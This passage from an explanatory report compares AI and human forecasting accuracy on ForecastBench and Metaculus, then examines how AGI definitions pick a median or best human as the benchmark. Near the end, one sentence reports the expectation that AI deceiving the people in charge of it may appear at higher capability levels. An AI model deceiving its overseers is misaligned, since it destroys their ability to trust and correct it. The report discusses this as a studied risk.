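| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

### Passing the public

The public's median forecast ranked second in 2024, behind the superforecasters and 0.001 ahead of the best model. That gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either score, so AI was level with the public overall in July 2024, and it was ahead on data questions.

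By October 2025 the public's median had dropped to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. AI therefore passed the public outright sometime between July 2024 and February 2025, well before the new ranking appeared.

A looser test could give an earlier date. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.132 in the July 2024 round, which might also count as indistinguishable from the public's 0.121, but it had access to the market prices. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent.

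### Catching up with the superforecasters

GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. These figures differ from the 2024 ones because the benchmark now adjusts each score for question difficulty. The adjustment is necessary because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. On market questions, it compares a forecaster's score with that of the market price. On data questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

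Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (March 2026), Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds projected a later date, either March or May 2027, depending on the scale used for the trend.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi, the leading system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin about 41 per cent of the time.

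The projections concerned equal scores, while parity requires only close ones, so the announcement does not prove the projections wrong. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reproduces the institute's post from that day, in which the superforecasters' median is still in the top row of the results table.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data, dates this to 29 June. That is exactly 50 days after 10 May 2026, the date in the system's name, and new entries wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard. The forecasts behind the result therefore probably began in May.

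| Crossing test | Level with or past the public | Level with or past the superforecasters | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to tell apart | July 2024 | May 2026 | 22 months |
| Better score on data questions | July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 months |
| Better overall score | By February 2025 | Not shown by July 2026 | At least 17 months |

The March 2026 date is uncertain. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that month, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved.

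Using the announcement dates would make the crossing seem much shorter. The institute reported in October 2025 that AI had passed the public, and nine months later, in July 2026, that it had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

### A crowd's median is harder to beat than one of its members

Although people often describe ForecastBench's lower human level as the median member of the public, it is really the median of about 49 people's forecasts. A typical member of the group would probably score much worse. An invented example with three events, all of which happen, shows why:

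| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.24 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Cara | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Median of the three | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.04 |
| AI | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.09 |

Each person makes one bad mistake, but on a different event, so the median forecast is never the mistaken one. The AI scores much better than each of the three people but worse than the median of their forecasts.

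Real groups gain less from pooling because their members share some mistakes. The superforecasters may have shared more mistakes than most groups do, because halfway through the nine days they could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares a single model with a crowd, and asked how the best model would do against individual superforecasters. An exact rule helps here, although it applies to a group's mean forecast rather than its median:

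average of the members' scores = score of their mean forecast + spread

The spread is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the group's mean. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters' pooled forecast by 0.020, or about 0.14 squared. So if individual superforecasters typically differed from their group's mean by 14 percentage points, GPT-4.5 had already matched the average superforecaster in 2025. Karger and colleagues planned to release the individual forecasts, which would let anyone calculate the actual spread.

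Using individuals instead of group medians would also make the start date earlier. Members of the public probably disagree with one another more than superforecasters do, so a typical member's accuracy is further below that of the group's median forecast. The start date might then move earlier by more than the end date, which would lengthen the time AI takes to cross the range.

The leading AI entries pool forecasts too. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI averaged eight forecasts from its model, while Cassi combined forecasts from several models. The top of the leaderboard is therefore closer to a comparison between pooled AI forecasts and pooled human forecasts than the reader's objection suggests.

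### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate contest between AI programs, or bots, and hand-picked professional forecasters, who answer a subset of the bots' questions in the same season (Metaculus, *FutureEval*). In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 93.5 per cent of the time.

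The table shows the bot team's score against the professionals in each season, where zero means the teams did equally well. The ranges for earlier seasons come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last is estimated from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
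| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

Almost all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Wilson finds no significant change between the two 2026 seasons.

Individual rankings give a different result. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in summer 2026, so AI had not reached the end of the range by the best-human criterion. But the best bot came fifth, ahead of the other six professionals, and so passed the typical-expert criterion. This may be partly due to luck, because it compares the median of ten people with the best of 274 bots. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

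A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. Taking the median removes mistakes that only a few members make, but it doesn't help when most members forecast badly.

How well a bot appears to do in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. Only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them, slightly below the middle. More specialised bots did better. In August 2026, with the summer Cup still under way, de Neufville found bots in five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup, but describes such tournaments as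 closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

| End point | Has AI reached it? |
|---|---|
| Median forecast of about 49 members of the public | Yes, by February 2025 |
| Typical Metaculus professional | Yes, by one season's ranking (summer 2026) |
| Team of ten Metaculus professionals | Too close to tell apart (2026) |
| Median forecast of about eight superforecasters in 2024 | Too close to tell apart (2026) |
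| Best Metaculus professional | Not in summer 2026 |
| Superforecasters working as a full team | Not tested |

The Metaculus results can't be used to fill in the last row. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters are not Good Judgment's own superforecasters, who work in teams and combine their forecasts.

### Too close to tell apart

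Parity is a strange test of whether AI has crossed a point in the human range, because it is easier to pass with less data. When the two sides answer fewer questions, chance could explain a wider gap between them.

For example, bots on Metaculus trailed the professionals by 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024, but the range of uncertainty just included zero. Under a parity test, AI would have matched the professionals that quarter, then fallen significantly behind again in each of the next two seasons.

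*Foresight Arena* cites a 2024 study in which the combined forecast of twelve language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of an ordinary crowd of 925 people. Karger and colleagues note that the study's forecasting tournament had few questions, which limited its power to detect a difference.

A stricter test would set a margin in advance and require the whole range of uncertainty to lie inside it. With a margin of five points either way, the spring 2026 result would pass. The summer result would fail because its estimate is less precise, even though the gap was smaller. The five-point margin is arbitrary, but it would at least stop a small contest from producing an early crossing date.

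The superforecasters' record on market questions is also short. Dominus counts only 57 such questions from July 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, but these carry as much weight in the overall score as 521 forecasts on data questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says the ranges overlap substantially and that its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

### A human baseline from 2024

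Good Judgment answered the parity announcement eight days later in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single exercise two years earlier.

Any end point has to refer to people at a stated time, so a fixed date is not a fault in itself. But today's systems answer different questions from the superforecasters, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute accepts becomes less reliable with time. Superforecasters may also have improved since 2024, partly by using AI, so matching the old baseline does not show that AI would match them now.

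The published numbers can mislead as well. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Higher is better on this scale, and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index fell because it was rescaled based on the difficulty of all the market questions in the pool. The best AI scored 75.8 in April, so anyone who compared that with the superforecasters' August figure would put the date when AI overtook them too early.

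Good Judgment also objects to the conditions in 2024. About eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas its ordinary projects use 16 or more, with structured pooling and the chance to revise forecasts as news arrives. The company says the superforecasters worked largely alone, which is only partly right because Karger and colleagues included a stage for discussion. Still, a larger team with more time would probably have set a higher end point.

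The choice of questions may favour AI too. Language models can look up long series of statistics much faster than people, and Good Judgment argues that even some market questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really data questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also doubts the relevance of some questions, including ones about chess players' Elo ratings. If the end point is skill at judging new political crises, these questions are weak evidence of whether AI has reached it.

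### Hundreds of entries and one human group

By August 2026, Dominus could test 527 AI and human entries on market questions. With so many entries, an AI may outscore the superforecasters by luck. Suppose 20 systems are slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 10 per cent chance of outscoring them. If these chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one system will do so. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which superforecasters raised this concern. Even so, their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public.

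Luck is a less convincing explanation when several companies get similar results. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard for data questions. But three of the 17 came from one company, and entries that use the same commercial models are likely to be lucky on the same questions.

Dominus also tested whether each entry did better than the market price it had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly did better than the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. This argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for already being at the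 top of the leaderboard.

### Copying the market

Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment objects that the July 2026 announcement includes no analysis of whether the newer systems do the same.

The human forecasters also saw market prices on all 90 of their market questions, so access to prices gave AI no special advantage over them. But it means that scores on these questions partly reflect the accuracy of the market. Dominus calculates that anyone who repeated the price shown would get a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters got 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the price. Copying the more recent price from the day the forecasts were due would score only 72.3.

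Most other AI entries did not improve on the market price. The institute's own test models had a median index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50 per cent. If the crossing test required forecasts made without market prices, the July 2026 result would not count, and both sides would have to forecast again.

The Metaculus contest avoids part of this problem. When the series began in 2024, Metaculus collected forecasts from the bots and the professionals before revealing the community's prediction, so neither group could copy it.

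### The new superforecaster round

The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, along with updated data questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. As of early December, it does not appear to have published results. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote on 19 November that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, but he still cited the July comparison. The experts he consulted thought top superforecasters were still better at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

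Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaw as the old one, because its human forecasts will start to go out of date as soon as the round ends. It proposes a continuing contest in which people and AI answer the same questions from real decision-makers, revise their forecasts as events unfold and publish them on an open dashboard.

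## Definitions of general AI that use a median or best human

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, so anyone who defines it has to choose a human level for many tasks at once. Researchers at Google DeepMind start from the median skilled adult. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, mostly uses the best human. It also uses the gap between the median and the best human to define levels of skill that no human has reached.

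### Percentiles of skilled adults

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by the share of people they can match.

| Level | Required performance | Compared with | Example at one kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Nobody | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal or slightly better | An unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile | Adults with the skill | Siri |
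| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Adults with the skill | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Adults with the skill | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | All humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish |

A system earns a general rating, such as "Competent AGI", if it reaches that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks is enough, though they expect it to be very high and below 100 per cent. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging in September 2023. A revised version from September 2025 keeps those ratings, so they do not cover current systems. It also renames level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso".

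Level 1 compares a program with unskilled people and level 2 (Competent) compares it with skilled ones, so the step between them is very large for a rare skill. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 adults can translate Portuguese. A program that matches the median translator does at least as well as 50 of the translators and the 900 adults who can't translate, which puts it at the 95th percentile of all adults. For a skill that everyone has, Competent means the 50th percentile of adults.

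Researchers can easily switch between comparing an AI with people in general and comparing it with people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Under their own rule, they should compare it with people who can draw, and it might then rank lower.

Level 4 is also very wide. In a game with 100,000 skilled players, it includes systems that would rank about 1,000th and systems that beat all but the very best player. The version of AlphaStar that placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players would be at the same level as Deep Blue.

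Morris and colleagues place older definitions of AGI at different levels. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They match this to Competent AGI, and they match OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to Exceptional AGI. Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore just be comparing AI with different humans.

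### Educated adults instead of skilled ones

Several of the same researchers have since proposed another comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving these adults and AI systems the same tests under the same conditions. This group resembles the "well-educated adult" whose versatility and proficiency are the standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

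The new group sets a lower bar than the old one for specialist skills. For example, the median adult who finished secondary school knows far less law than the median lawyer.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the sample's median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the people. This is true for each faculty, but it isn't the same half each time. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, and the same share would be below it on all ten. Real scores are related, so both groups would be larger, but each would still be less than half of the sample. A system that passes this "median" test is therefore more evenly capable than a typical person.

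Their strongest example is a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They consider requiring it to match the highest score in the sample instead, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate. The ImageNet studies had this difficulty, since one more recruit could have raised the best human score. But the caption to the paper's chart describes the same example as a system that beats the sample maximum. In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten would score between those two standards.

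### The best coder and the best researcher

The AI Futures Project is interested in when AI will take over the work of improving AI, and its milestones follow that process. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define four:

- A superhuman coder does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human coder.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job as well as the best human researcher.
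- A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human by twice the gap between an automated median researcher at a leading AI company and the superhuman AI researcher.
- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professional at every cognitive task, measured against the median professional in the whole field.

The short definition of a superhuman coder refers to the best human coder, but the full one refers to the best engineer at the AI company. These are different people if the best coder in the world works elsewhere. The full definition also requires that the company be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

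The project also used a best-human criterion for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which the median human run scored 0.66 after eight hours. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set the end point at 1.5, their estimate of the best human's average score. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best, which was close to the median human run but only 40 per cent of the best human's estimated average.

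### The human range as a unit

Forecasters can't define a level above the best human by comparison with a more skilled person, so they need another measure. The AI Futures Project uses the gap between the median and the best human as a unit, and defines higher levels by how many of these units they are above the best human.

Suppose researchers' skill runs along a simple scale on which the best researcher scores B and the median researcher M. The superintelligent researcher scores

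B + 2(B − M) = 3B − 2M.

| Median | Best | Gap | Superintelligent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 120 |

Lowering the median by one point raises the target for the later milestone by two. In chess or Go, by contrast, choosing a weaker beginner lengthens the time AI takes to cross the human range but doesn't change the champion's level.

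Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap between the median and best researchers in doublings, because they think the value of researchers' work varies multiplicatively. If the best researcher is k times as good as the median, the superintelligent one is k² times as good as the best. They asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For "research taste" alone (choosing good experiments and learning from them), it was 3.25 times.

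The forecast uses the lower figure, 3.25. Its square is about 10.6, so a superintelligent researcher would be roughly ten times as good as the best human. With the higher figure, 6.25, it would be about 39 times as good.

The choice of company matters even more. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. If k were measured from the worldwide median, it would be between 9.75 and 32.5, and a superintelligent researcher would have to be between 95 and about 1,060 times as good as the best human.

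### The same change in years

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate how long each step would take if people did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. They assume that AI matches the median company researcher after 10 years' worth of research and the best after 15, a 50% increase in accumulated research. Going from the best researcher to the superintelligent one takes twice as many doublings, so the total has to grow by 50% twice more, to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years, or about 19 years after AI matches the best researcher.

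In general, if matching the median takes m years and matching the best takes b years, the next step takes

b × [(b/m)² − 1] years.

In every row of the table, b is 15 and the median researcher varies. The first row is invented. The last two rows are based on the guesses about researchers worldwide and on the assumption that skill grows with research at the same rate as in the original estimate, where a fivefold gain in skill takes 50% more research.

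| Median researcher | Years to match the median | Years from median to best | Years from best to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the company's | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| The company's | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Worldwide, 3 times weaker | 7.6 | 7.4 | 44 |
| Worldwide, 10 times weaker | 5.6 | 9.4 | 93 |

Moving the median from 12 years to 5.6 triples the time from median to best but multiplies the next step by about 11. The project's own alternative case gives 60 years for a different reason, since it leaves the median at 10 years and assumes that matching the best takes 20.

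These differences are large but fall within the forecast's uncertainty, as its 80 per cent range for this step runs from 2.3 to 380 years. These figures are not calendar years, because the project expected AI researchers to speed up the work so much that the 19 years would pass in about four months.

### The December 2025 wording

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) changed most of the definitions:

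| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Best engineer, with 30 times the speed and copies | The company's whole human coding staff |
| AI research | Best researcher, with 30 times the speed and copies | A human research staff who are all as skilled as the best |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Twice the gap, in doublings | Twice the gap, in standard deviations |
| All cognitive tasks | None at this level | Top human experts |
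| Superintelligence | Twice the gap from the field's actual median | Twice the gap from a standardised median |

The new coding milestone, the Automated Coder, has to be as productive alone as the company's human coders would be without AI. The comparison is now with the whole coding staff instead of the best engineer, so it is closer to a typical-expert criterion. The milestone is also easier to reach because it drops the requirement for speed and copies.

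To measure an AI in standard deviations, the project finds where it would rank among an unlimited number of hypothetical researchers drawn from the process that produced the company's staff. The median is always zero on this scale, so the superintelligent researcher's score is three times the best researcher's. The best of 100 people drawn from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The target is therefore about 7.5 at a company with 100 researchers and 9.7 at one with 1,000, which means that hiring more researchers can make the milestone harder to reach. Only about one person in 30 trillion would be at least 7.5 standard deviations above the median.

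Some professions are small and select while others take almost anyone, so their medians aren't comparable. To address this in its definition of superintelligence, the project redefined the "median professional" as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job. In a select profession, this person is weaker than the real median professional, which widens the gap between the median and the best and makes superintelligence harder to reach.

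The new level between the best researcher and superintelligence is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. The project describes it as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The detailed test is whether it could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Ordinary workers hold most of those jobs, so the test is closer to a typical-expert criterion than to the best-human one implied by the name. The test also uses jobs rather than tasks, a difference that put forecasts 69 years apart in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

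### Which forecasts moved because of evidence?

The new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than one version of the old model did with its central settings. The project used the old definition of a superhuman coder for both dates, so none of the delay comes from the new definitions. Only about 0.6 years came from slower-than-expected growth in the length of tasks AI could complete. Most of the rest came from changes to the model, such as assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding.

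Comparing Lifland's headline forecasts understates how far his timeline slipped. His median was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025, and early 2032 for the Automated Coder at the start of 2026. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone, so his forecast for the same milestone must have slipped by more than the two years between these dates.

In 2026 the forecasts moved back towards the present. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone was still essentially the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts changed mostly because of new evidence. Recent models had continued a fast upward trend in the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of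 task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This reason for the shift in his median is harder to classify, because the milestone stayed the same but the benchmark score required for it fell. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of the shift.

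Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) provide a check that doesn't depend on that threshold. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they compared events with AI 2027, a scenario they helped write, and found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added two ways of predicting the same milestone, one from AI companies' revenue and the other from how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates.

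The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who then expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028.

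Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They worked out that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The November post also words the milestones more loosely. It places the superhuman AI researcher milestone at roughly the point where a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI, whereas the December version referred to the best researcher at the company. It describes TED-AI in one place as AI that can automate "all white-collar work" and in another as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Taken literally, these definitions make both milestones harder than before, so the earlier dates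 must come from the evidence and what the forecasters inferred from it rather than the new wording.

### Replacing anyone or doing most of the work

A best-human definition marks the point at which AI can replace anyone. If an AI only matches the median researcher, a company still has good reason to keep the better half of its researchers, and the survey of AI company employees suggests that the best are worth several median ones. Once AI matches the best researchers, human skill no longer limits the research. Morris and colleagues also expect many of the most extreme risks, such as AI that deceives the people in charge of it, to appear at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels.

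But Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures weaken this argument. They estimate that making every researcher at a company 30 times as fast would make progress 7 times as fast, and that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply this by 3. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher would multiply it by only 2.5. On these guesses, many fast copies of the existing staff would make progress about 21 times as fast, without any AI that matches the best human. The December definition dropped the requirements for speed and numbers and kept the one for skill, which contributes least.

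A typical-expert definition marks the point at which AI can do most of a profession's work. Employers already pay the half of skilled adults who are at or below the median, so an AI at that level meets a standard they accept, and they can use it for most of that work if it is cheap enough. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI could bring rapid social change. The argument for this definition is strongest for work such as bookkeeping, where competent work is usually enough, and weakest for research, where a few people may make most of the important discoveries.

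The choice between a median and a best human matters more the longer AI takes to get from one level to the other. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs of their model that fit METR's estimate for November, AI typically matches the median company researcher's research taste in September 2026, and the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The typical expert and the best human are then about five months apart. The gap grows when the runs must also fit the slower progress of May 2026. In chess, AI took 23 years to get from master level to the top rating.
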